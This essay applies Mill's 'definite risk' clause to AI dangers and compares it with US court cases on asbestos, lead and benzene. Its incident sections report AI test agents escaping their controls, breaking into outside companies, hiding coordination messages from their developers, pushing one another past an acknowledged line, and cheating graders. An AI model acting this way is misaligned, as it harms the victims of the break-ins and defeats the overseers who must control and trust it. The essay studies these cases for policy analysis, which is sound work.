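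Mill thinks people correct their mistakes through both discussion and experience, so he might also have cared that restrictions on AI, unlike taxes, can keep people from learning by experience. A law that merely delays a model's release leaves its developer free to argue that the model is safe and to test it. A law against training such models would leave him free to argue but would prevent the experiment that might prove him right, and in that respect it comes closer to what Mill condemns. On the other hand, Mill's confidence in human judgement depends on our being able to correct our mistakes. Nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone, so he would have had a reason to treat such a mistake differently from a bad tax.

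The best quotation for the other side comes from chapter IV of *On Liberty*, where Mill, speaking for himself, imagines an ideal public that leaves people free "in all uncertain matters" and forbids only what "universal experience has condemned". He is discussing how the public interferes with personal conduct, and he goes on to complain about people who want to forbid others to eat pork or to enjoy themselves on Sundays. If he meant the passage to apply to every kind of conduct, the AI developer would have a very good defence, since there is no universal experience of advanced AI. But he does not say that society must leave people free to endanger others whenever the danger is uncertain.

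When conduct affects others, Mill trusts the majority, "though often wrong", because people are judging their own interests. He doesn't require expert opinion or consensus. His reason works well for a drunk policeman, whose failings any householder can understand, but less well for an AI model. Ordinary people know that they don't want to die, but they can't tell whether a particular model might kill them without asking experts, who disagree.

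Mill described a similar problem in *The Spirit of the Age*, a newspaper series of 1831. He thought that a united body of teachers, such as the medieval clergy, could get the uninformed majority to accept its views, and that in his own time there was no one most people habitually deferred to. He was writing about moral authority rather than danger, but the comparison suggests that the public has no duty to defer to either camp when experts are divided, without suggesting that it loses its right to decide.

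How likely a disaster is may be a technical question for experts, but how much danger people should have to live with is not. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* makes a similar point about biological research that could do great harm as well as good. Expert reviewers in the study disagreed substantially about the projects' risks and how to manage them, so reviewers at different institutions probably apply different standards, which can't all match what the public would accept. The paper concludes that decisions should arguably follow the public's tolerance for risk, just as air safety regulators should consider how much risk passengers will accept when deciding what to spend on preventing crashes.

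### Whether a large enough harm can make up for indefiniteness

Price was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. His title, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up the safety management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. If he is right, an AI catastrophe might be serious enough to count even though experts disagree about it.

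Price, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, bases the rule on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price thinks wrongly dismissing the danger from AI would be by far the worse mistake, so people who want to dismiss it have to meet a much higher standard of proof.

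Price uses commercial aviation to show how low the bar should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident in every 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The sceptic's 0.01% is a thousand times higher, and even a forecast of one in a million is ten times higher. Almost all the experts would agree that AI exceeds a limit this low.

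The comparison is flawed because the aviation figure is for a single flight, whereas the forecasts cover a whole technology for most of a century. Over a few years, air travel is practically certain to produce an accident. There is also no obvious reason to keep the threshold at one in 10 million. An airliner might carry 160 people, and the world's eight billion people are 50 million times as many. If the threshold falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it falls to one in 500 trillion. Nobody can tell whether a danger's probability is above or below that, so we would have to take seriously any disaster that somebody could imagine.

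Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but says it does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are nowhere near tiny. They aren't, but people disagree about whether to believe them, and Price's advice to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm does not help much when other experts disagree with them. His better answer is that we often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, since doing nothing is also a decision.

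Tokson would choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, a rule known as maximin. The rule doesn't require agreement on a probability, but Tokson applies it only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", so the dispute about how likely the catastrophe is still matters. And if restricting AI could also end in catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, the worst cases may be equally bad, and then maximin doesn't favor either policy.

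Mill's clause does not mention the size of the damage, but in some cases size must be able to make up for a low probability. Mill would surely leave alone a man who hits somebody on one drunken evening in ten thousand. But if the man would instead blow up the town's gunpowder store on that evening, the town would have good reason to keep him away from drink or from the gunpowder. Where nobody has breached a specific duty, the probability of harm needed to justify interference can reasonably depend on how bad the harm would be.

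The size of a claimed danger cannot make up for a lack of evidence. If a man claims that his neighbour's kettle might kill one person, and then says it might kill a million, he has given no one a better reason to believe him. Price thinks we need less evidence before taking a greater danger seriously, but we still need some.

One phrase in *On Liberty* might support a stronger conclusion. Mill says that contingent injury is an inconvenience that society "can afford to bear" for the sake of freedom. If he tolerates such injuries, like the loss of some of a drinker's labour, because society can bear them, his reason does not cover an injury that would end society. The risk would still not be definite, but Mill would have no argument for tolerating it.

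The phrase probably can't support that much. Mill's critic in the same chapter also appeals to the size of the harm, saying that if self-destructive conduct were very common, hardly any crime would do more to reduce "the general sum of good". Mill does not reply that society may step in once the total harm is large enough. But he does say that such conduct affects society at large only "in a minor degree", so he may have been denying that the loss was great rather than that its size matters.

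Mill also had a good reason to distrust arguments from enormous harms. The censor in chapter II wants to suppress doctrines that he thinks dangerous to mankind "either in this life or in another". If the size of a harm could make up for weak evidence, a persecutor who believes that heresy sends people to hell for ever would need hardly any evidence to justify himself. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in the argument that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny chance of it should be everyone's first concern.

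Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who would restrict freedom because of it. Both can be right, because they are talking about different decisions. Price's rule is about when a journal or a government may stop paying attention to a danger, and he never says that a one-in-ten-million chance entitles anyone to forbid anything. A government can study what AI companies' models might do, or warn people about it, without having jurisdiction over the companies, but it needs jurisdiction to compel them, and for that Mill requires a definite risk.

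## Which AI dangers meet the test

Catastrophic AI risk is too broad a category to be definite or indefinite as a whole. It includes both the kind of break-in that has already happened and human extinction, which may never happen. Saeri and colleagues distinguish the category of weapons and cyberattacks, which covers only harm that people do on purpose using AI, from "dangerous capabilities", which also covers accidents and AI systems with goals of their own. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon would fall under both.

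On Miller's account of the corn dealer, the difference matters because a speaker is less responsible for a riot if his audience had time to think first. If a criminal misuses a developer's model, the developer can say that the criminal chose to commit the crime. The developer has no criminal to blame if its own system breaks into another company during a test.

### Break-ins by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, running programs and visiting websites. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It meant to keep them off the internet, but they got round its controls. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into some of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. No human told them to do this;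 they were looking for answers to very hard problems that OpenAI had set them.

Hugging Face lost some private data and some of its services' passwords and keys. The agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published before it knew whose agents had attacked it, reports that staff rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, called in outside investigators and advised users to replace their access tokens. Staff found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets, but they were still checking whether customers had lost data. The agents had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud service. Neither company's account gives a cost for the damage.

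Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the agents may not have thought they were cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". But in records that OpenAI released in August, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the group carried on. Motive makes little difference to whether Mill's clause applies. In Mill's example, Barnwell would have been hanged whatever he wanted the money for, and Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines regardless of the agents' intentions.

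Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. It found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations on separate occasions (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), one model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) describes a fourth case, which the company found in September. Anthropic went looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure, so other developers may have similar incidents that they haven't noticed.

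Large developers are no longer the only source of these break-ins. In October 2026, WorkOS, an American technology company, lost customers' names, phone numbers, email addresses and parts of their conversations with its sales and support staff. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that a security researcher came forward to say that an AI tool he was testing had accidentally left its test environment. He said he had deleted the data and shared it with nobody. WorkOS and an outside firm checked his evidence and confirmed that his tool was responsible, but nobody has publicly explained how it got out.

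In another case that autumn, an attacker set an AI agent to steal access to expensive AI models. The agent tried for two weeks to get into the AI company Perplexity and failed, but it broke into two other companies. Perplexity discovered those breaches while investigating the attack and has not named the companies. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the agent took control of a customer's workspace at one of them and collected stored passwords at the other.

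On the specificity reading, these break-ins easily count, because we can say what the damage was and name many of the victims. The evidence is good too. Hugging Face described the attack before OpenAI admitted to it, and the two accounts agree. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report. The evidence for Anthropic's incidents comes mainly from Anthropic itself, but a company has little reason to invent such a story about itself.

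As for likelihood, these reports cover about nine outside organisations in less than a year. We can't calculate a rate per test because no one has published the number of tests that ended without incident, and OpenAI has since tightened its controls. But WorkOS lost its data three months after the Hugging Face breach became news. A magistrate with a similar record of a man's drunken evenings would readily call him dangerous.

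More break-ins of this kind are therefore a definite risk on all three readings, but they are far from catastrophic. On the Delphi study's scale, a loss of $1 million to $100 million is only "substantial", two levels below the top.

### Large cyberattacks

An attack that shut down a country's hospitals or emptied its banks could reach the top level of harm. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The framework is concerned with severe harm, which that version defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions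 of dollars in damage.

The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests for help with hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of the runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The attacks were simulated, so they caused no damage, and their rate can't be converted into an annual probability of disaster. But the testers did not work for OpenAI, and the newer model completed such attacks more than four times as often as the older one.

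There is also evidence about defences such as cryptographic systems, which protect things like payments and private messages. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The next day, White House officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had said in a joint statement, listed by NSA (2026), that AI was rapidly transforming cyber risk.

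A large cyberattack passes the specificity reading, because we can describe what would happen if a hospital lost its records or a bank its accounts, and who would suffer. There is strong evidence that AI systems have the necessary skills, some of it from a government that did not build them. There is no evidence of an AI-driven attack on that scale, and none of the break-ins above came close. The Delphi panel still put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years at more than 10%, even with sensible precautions.

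Even if that figure were ten times too high, the danger would still be comparable to many that governments already guard against. Large cyberattacks are therefore the strongest candidate for a definite risk among the catastrophic dangers.

A developer could reply that most such attacks would happen only if a criminal chose to carry them out. A burglar's choice does not excuse Mill's drunk policeman, because he had taken on a duty to stop burglars. It is not obvious that an AI developer has taken on a similar duty to stop hackers.

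### Biological and chemical weapons

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, and it had already tried and failed with biological weapons. People worry that AI might supply the skills such groups lack.

The best experiment on this question so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and others only the internet, and all attempted tasks resembling the laboratory work needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

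These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With numbers this small, we can't rule out a large effect. If AI had doubled the true rate of success from 6% to 12%, we would expect about nine successes against five, and chance could easily produce or hide a gap of that size. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The participants used models from the middle of 2025, which are much weaker than those available now. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but we can learn little from it about today's models, and even less about people who already have some training.

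Anthropic's judgement about trained people is more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements are consistent with the trial, since a model can help a well-funded team without helping a beginner.

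The evidence reading requires grounds that others can inspect, but publishing a full account of how a model helped someone with a weapon would help others do the same. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep such evidence secret, and they also have an interest in hiding it when it is embarrassing. A sensible compromise would count evidence as open to inspection if qualified outsiders with no stake in the company can see it, much as courts sometimes hear sensitive evidence in private. By that standard, a company's own verdict on its model does not establish much until such outsiders have seen the evidence.

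The harm from a biological or chemical attack is specific enough. It is death by infection or poisoning, and the victims are members of the public, whom Mill counts even when nobody can name them in advance. Likelihood is harder to judge, because an attack needs a group with the will, the money and the materials as well as the knowledge, and there is little on record from which to estimate how often these would occur together. But since an epidemic could kill millions, a fairly small probability should be enough. Whether the risk is definite then depends on whether AI adds noticeably to the existing danger, and the published evidence on that is mixed.

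### Loss of control and extinction

The July incident offers some evidence about two of the abilities that a loss of control would require, evading oversight and carrying out plans.

Agents evaded oversight for weeks. OpenAI had intended many of them to work alone, but it found that from May onwards they had been leaving messages for one another in internal software, which they used as a noticeboard. Staff rebuilt the software in early July and wiped the messages without understanding what they were. The agents soon set up another board. METR estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

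The agents also planned to some extent, dividing the work so that some looked for flaws and others for passwords. Some stopped thinking about the task OpenAI had given them and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group. This is close to what people who worry about instrumental convergence predicted, since access is useful for almost any purpose. In one exchange, an agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

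The same account contains reasons for caution. The agents got in each other's way and ignored one another's requests. Most had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, and carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were also using an unusually large amount of computation to reason, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its public products. A sceptic could say that this is what happens when someone gives tireless software an impossible problem and leaves a loophole, and that the remedy is to close the loophole. A worried person could answer that customers will also give agents impossible problems and will often leave loopholes.

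Nothing comparable has happened with the later steps. Outside experiments, nobody has reported an AI system that kept running after its developer tried to stop it, or that earned money and rented computers for long without human help. OpenAI ended the test runs and locked away the model that had driven the attack. No system has yet taken control of weapons or factories against their owners' wishes, or kept control of them while governments tried to take them back. Killing everyone would require all of these steps, or another route, no part of which anyone has seen.

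The three readings therefore give different results for loss of control and for extinction. The tendency of agents to escape their limits is specific and well documented, and they have done it often enough for people to expect it again. The victims of extinction are easy to identify, but people who warn of it usually can't say which systems would cause it or how. Even after the July incident, the later steps towards extinction are conjecture, so it fails on the evidence reading. On the likelihood reading, the answer depends on whose estimates one believes and where one sets the threshold.

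### Whether small damage makes larger damage definite

People who want to restrict AI companies will say this separation is artificial, because the break-ins are early examples of the same danger. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

Engineers had found burned seals on the space shuttle's boosters after several flights before Challenger. Managers took some comfort from the safe landings, but Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to burn, so the burning showed that something was wrong that nobody understood. Likewise, OpenAI had never meant its agents to reach the internet. The agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines, and the damage was limited because they used that access to look for test answers. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done far more. Mill thought a single occurrence could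 prove that a cause adequate to produce an event exists, and here the cause of a much larger loss seems to have been present without the motive. OpenAI also expects many other models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

The opposing argument is that causing a larger harm often takes more than scaling up whatever caused a smaller one. Organisations whose failure would kill people, such as power stations, usually defend themselves better than a company like Hugging Face. Perplexity's defences stopped every attempt by the attacker's agent. Victims also learn, so last year's break-ins may make next year's harder. And the reasoning from a stolen dataset to the end of humanity resembles the prosecution of Thomas Hardy. In both, each step sounds plausible once one accepts the step before it, and the accused is blamed for something far removed from what he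 did.

Small cases can't tell us how often to expect a catastrophe, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose AI agents cause ten break-ins a year that cost about $1 million each. A catastrophe costing $100 billion would be 100,000 times as large, or five tenfold increases in size. If break-ins become ten times rarer with each increase, we should expect the catastrophe about once in 10,000 years. If they become only three times rarer, we should expect it about once in 24 years. The ten small break-ins are consistent with both rates. Only cases of intermediate size could tell us which is nearer the truth, and those would do serious harm themselves.

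So small damage supports a claim about larger damage, but the support weakens as the larger damage depends on more things that have not happened. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's records and delayed urgent operations would need nothing new except a different target. That risk seems as definite as the one to Hugging Face, though less likely. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would need many such successes at once, or one against something that thousands of organisations share, and the UK Institute's tests suggest that the second is possible. Nearly every step between a break-in and extinction would be new. The Hugging Face breach should make a reasonable person somewhat more worried about extinction, because it removes one reason to think that such systems would stay where their developers put them, but the later steps remain unobserved.

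### Whether safety promises put a developer in the policeman's position

If AI developers have specific duties like the policeman's, then under the specificity reading a breach is enough by itself to meet the test, and the dispute over probabilities matters much less.

Everyone already has a general duty to take care not to harm others. A locksmith who tries out a new tool on his neighbours' doors, thinking they are the practice doors in his workshop, owes them for the damage, and a developer whose agents enter another company's computers is in much the same position. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. An internal team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident in July did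 not know what it meant. That looks like neglect. But this general duty is less precise than the policeman's duties, and nobody can say how much care it requires without knowing how much danger there is.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes nearer to that. Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. The signatories accept that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. They promise internal controls to monitor their models and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They also promise an internal team and an independent outside auditor to check the controls, and a board committee to receive the reports.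 They say they are committed to all this whether or not the law requires it.

These promises had no dates at first. On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that they will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date.

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, while discussing whether people may dissolve their engagements, Mill says that if someone encourages another person, by a promise or by conduct, to rely on his continuing to act in a certain way, "a new series of moral obligations arises". Those obligations may be overruled but cannot be ignored. The AI companies encouraged people to rely on them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended". A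 signatory that has no auditor in January will have broken a clear, checkable promise to a public that its leaders had invited to trust it. That obligation seems distinct enough to satisfy Mill, at least for the part of the clause that concerns morality.

The resemblance to the policeman is still incomplete. A police force decides what its constables must do and dismisses those who don't do it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies have not accepted a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and that they will settle the standards among themselves. The accord also creates no legal requirement. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding". Since the clause sends cases to morality as well as to law, Mill would not think less of a duty for being only moral,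 but he might think less of one that can be rewritten by the person who owes it.

Companies do rewrite their own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops more dangerous models, included a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if a competitor was close behind. A policeman can resign, but he can't change the rules halfway through a shift to let himself drink. A company that openly changes its policy before breaking it has probably not wronged anyone who had time to adjust. But people who live near the danger may have no way to adjust, and announcing the change does little for them.

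The signatories promised to monitor, check and report, but none of the passages quoted above commits them to stop training a model that turns out to be dangerous, or to keep it from the public. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company, OpenAI's breach of its promises would lie in the failure of its controls. Society would have jurisdiction over that failure, but this would not give it jurisdiction over the building of powerful models in general.

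Developers that never signed are in a different position. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary from an American law firm, notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't make them. This may well happen, but on Mill's principles it can't give those companies the kind of duty a policeman has, because they made no commitment. They would owe the same care as everyone else, measured by a standard that their competitors had helped to set. If only promises created precise duties, though, a careless developer could avoid them by promising nothing, and the most responsible companies would be the easiest to punish.

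The Delphi panel shows that the idea of a developer's duty has spread beyond the companies' own promises. Its members judged that developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and regulators, bore the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks, and that users and the general public were the most exposed. Saeri and colleagues call someone responsible if they can deal with a risk, ought to deal with it, or let the harm happen by failing to act. A developer may be responsible on any of these grounds without having a duty as definite as a policeman's. The panel's answers are a reason to give developers such duties, which the accord partly does.

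The table gives the result for each danger, leaving aside any promise its developer may have broken.

| Danger | Specific? | Established on grounds others can inspect? | Likely enough? | Definite risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More break-ins by AI agents, with stolen data and repair costs | Yes | Yes, from victims, developers and outside investigators | Yes, about nine organisations in a year | Yes, on every reading, but far below catastrophe |
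| A cyberattack that kills many people or costs $100 billion | Yes | Yes for the skills, no for an attack on that scale | Probably, though no rate exists | Probably |
| A biological or chemical attack that AI made possible | Yes | Partly; a weak result for novices, and a company's own finding for well-funded groups | Unknown, but a small chance may be enough | Arguable |
| AI agents escaping their developer's control for a time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
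| Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | The victims are clear, the means are not | No for the decisive steps | Disputed | Not on the evidence reading; otherwise unsettled |

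## How courts and legislators have handled disputed risks

After the United States passed new laws on pollution and workplace safety in the 1970s, judges had to decide how sure a regulator must be of a danger before restraining the company that creates it. In three leading cases, experts disagreed about the danger. The judges were interpreting statutes, not Mill, but they faced the same difficulty as anyone who applies his phrase "definite risk of damage" to AI.

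### Asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and, with a state permit, poured about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The federal government sued over water pollution in 1972. The case became one about cancer in June 1973, when the plaintiffs began to argue that the waste contained fibres practically identical to a form of asbestos. The fibres were in the air in Silver Bay and in Duluth's drinking water.

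The trial took 139 days, and the judge heard more than 100 witnesses. In April 1974 he ordered the company to stop the discharges at once, which meant closing the plant. The company appealed, and five Eighth Circuit judges reexamined the evidence in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975).

Asbestos workers died of lung cancer at five to eight times the expected rate, and of digestive tract cancers at two to three times, but they had breathed large amounts of dust. Nobody knew how much fibre was in the air of Silver Bay, and the experts could say only that there was more than in St Paul. Asbestos cancers take at least 20 years to develop, and the plant had been running for 19, so the absence of extra deaths there proved very little.

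The evidence about the drinking water was weaker still, because nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres did any harm. Researchers working for the court examined tissue from dead residents of Duluth who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, and found virtually no fibres. Before the results came in, Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, said that if the fibres did not turn up he would risk a professional opinion that there had been no danger so far. Afterwards the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to settle anything. One expert calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as much asbestos in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. The company's expert, using other assumptions, thought people would have to drink far more heavily contaminated water for 60 years to swallow a comparable amount.

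The trial judge had also appointed his own expert, Arnold Brown. Brown said that as a scientist he could not predict that anybody in Silver Bay would get cancer, but as a physician he thought that a substance known to cause cancer in humans should not be in the air or the water.

The appeal judges took much the same position. They did not find that harm was more likely than not, but they found a "reasonable medical concern" and held that this was enough to count as "endangering the health or welfare of persons" under federal water pollution law. They also held that the trial judge had been wrong to close the plant immediately. It employed more than 3,000 people, and the company now offered to spend $243 million on cleaner equipment and dumping its waste on land. The judges gave it a reasonable time to do this or shut down, but told it to start cutting its air emissions straight away, because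 the evidence that breathing the fibres was dangerous was better than the evidence about drinking them.

According to an EBSCO reference article, studies that Selikoff and other scientists began in 1973 failed to confirm any serious threat from Duluth's water, and the scare had died down by 1975. This doesn't show that the judges were mistaken, because a court that acts on risks of less than 50% should expect most of the harms it guards against never to happen, and the judges had been open about how little they knew.

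### Lead in petrol

While Reserve's case was going through the courts, judges in Washington were divided over lead. Refiners had added lead compounds to petrol since 1923, and cars put about 90% of the lead into the air. Lead is poisonous in high concentrations, but people also take it in from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the effect of the lead from petrol. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. It acted under a section of the Clean Air Act that let it control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare".

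The additive makers argued that the agency first had to prove actual harm. A three-judge panel struck the rule down in December 1974, with J. Skelly Wright dissenting. Three months later the Eighth Circuit quoted Wright's dissent with approval in the Reserve case. The full Washington court then reheard the additives case, and Wright wrote the judgment for a five-to-four majority, citing the Reserve decision in support. Because the two decisions rely partly on each other's reasoning, together they are weaker authority than they would be if the two courts had reached the same conclusion independently.

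In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge Wright of the D.C. Circuit reasoned that endangering someone means threatening harm, even if the harm never comes. A hurricane that turns away at the last moment has still endangered the town. The Ethyl Corporation argued that harm must at least be probable. Wright disagreed because danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser one. He did not specify how probable either harm had to be.

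Wright also wrote that the agency may draw conclusions from relationships that scientists suspect but have not fully confirmed, and from theoretical projections based on imperfect data. It may not act on "hunches or wild guesses". He thought it unreasonable to demand more, because scientists could not find a comparison group that had never been exposed to lead, and could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses. Regulators who waited for proof could only respond to harm that had already happened.

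Advocates of AI regulation can use almost all of this, since controlled experiments on human extinction are also impossible. But both courts had a great deal of evidence that the present debate lacks. Doctors had seen lead kill people and asbestos cause cancer, and the experts disagreed mainly about whether smaller amounts, or swallowed fibres, would have the same effect. The comparable evidence for AI covers break-ins and evasion of oversight, but nobody has seen AI destroy a society. A judge who followed Wright closely would find it much easier to uphold a rule against dangerous cyber capabilities than one based on the danger of extinction.

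Wright noticed that Congress had used different standards in different parts of the Clean Air Act. He read another section, which forces every state to draw up plans for controlling a pollutant, as requiring evidence of an actual adverse effect on health, because acting under it had such extensive consequences. And before the EPA bans a fuel additive, it must find that whatever replaces the additive will be less dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions on AI might increase the risk of extinction, and a legislature could deal with that objection in the same way, by making the regulator compare the alternatives first.

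### Benzene and the finding of significant risk

Benzene is an industrial liquid used in motor fuels and solvents, and it causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Oil companies and others challenged the new limit, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in 1980.

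Nobody disputed that benzene was dangerous at high concentrations, but the evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million was poor. A study of two Ohio factories found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, against an expected 1.4. The researchers first reported that these workers had breathed no more than 15 parts per million. But they had relied on a 1946 document that called the air "safe" at a time when anything up to 100 counted as safe, and at one factory the level had reached 1,000 in places. A study by Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2, and these three had apparently never breathed more than 9 parts per million. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in such a group only about once in 900 times. The researchers did not consider this proof, because all three men had probably worked with other chemicals that might cause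 cancer.

OSHA based its limit on its general policy for substances that cause cancer, not on either study. Under that policy, it assumed that no amount was safe unless industry proved otherwise, then set the lowest limit that companies could meet without ruin. The new limit would have cost about $266 million in equipment and lowered the exposure of about 35,000 workers. In the refineries that produced benzene, the equipment and the first year's running costs would have come to $82,000 per protected worker.

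Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA had to find that the workplace posed a "significant risk" of harm before setting any limit, and that it had not done so. A safe workplace need not be free of risk, he wrote, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. If the odds are one in a billion that somebody will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, he explained, the risk is clearly not significant. If they are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal, a reasonable person might well think the risk significant and do something about it. Stevens left the agency to draw its own line between the two. He said that it had "no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm" and could act on the best available evidence, without anything like scientific certainty.

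Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had unlawfully left the agency to make a choice that Congress should have made itself. Four justices dissented.

The industry's own testimony suggests that OSHA could have passed the test. One witness estimated that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a working life of 45 years, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk that Stevens had said a reasonable person might consider significant. OSHA had rejected this testimony because it believed no one could reliably estimate the number of deaths, and it lost the case because it would not make an estimate. In 1987, after estimating the risk, it adopted the limit it had first sought, 1 part per million.

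The test can also stop a regulator from acting when the experts agree. According to a Justice Department brief, in 1985 all the medical experts accepted that dust in cottonseed oil mills had some effect on the body similar to that of dust in cotton textile mills, and all recommended medical checks for the workers. Their agreement that the dust could be harmful did not establish how much harm it was doing, and the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk that a lower limit would reduce.

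### How the Benzene test compares with Mill's clause

Stevens required the agency to establish the risk before weighing costs against benefits, and he left open whether it had to weigh them at all. Mill likewise requires whoever wants to interfere to show a definite damage or risk before society discusses whether interfering would do any good. Both feared that a looser standard would allow too much interference. Stevens pointed out that thousands of substances in American workplaces were known or suspected carcinogens, so an agency that could act on any risk, however small, could impose enormous costs on industry for little benefit. Mill thought the Alliance's theory of social rights would justify any violation of liberty.

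But Stevens was concerned with likelihood, whereas Mill's main examples depend on specific duties. Everyone in the Benzene case knew what the harm was and which workers might suffer it, and the employers had broken no rule. Benzene in the air is therefore more like Mill's violent drinker than his policeman. Stevens's two illustrations give a rough idea of the odds that matter, which Mill never did for the drinker.

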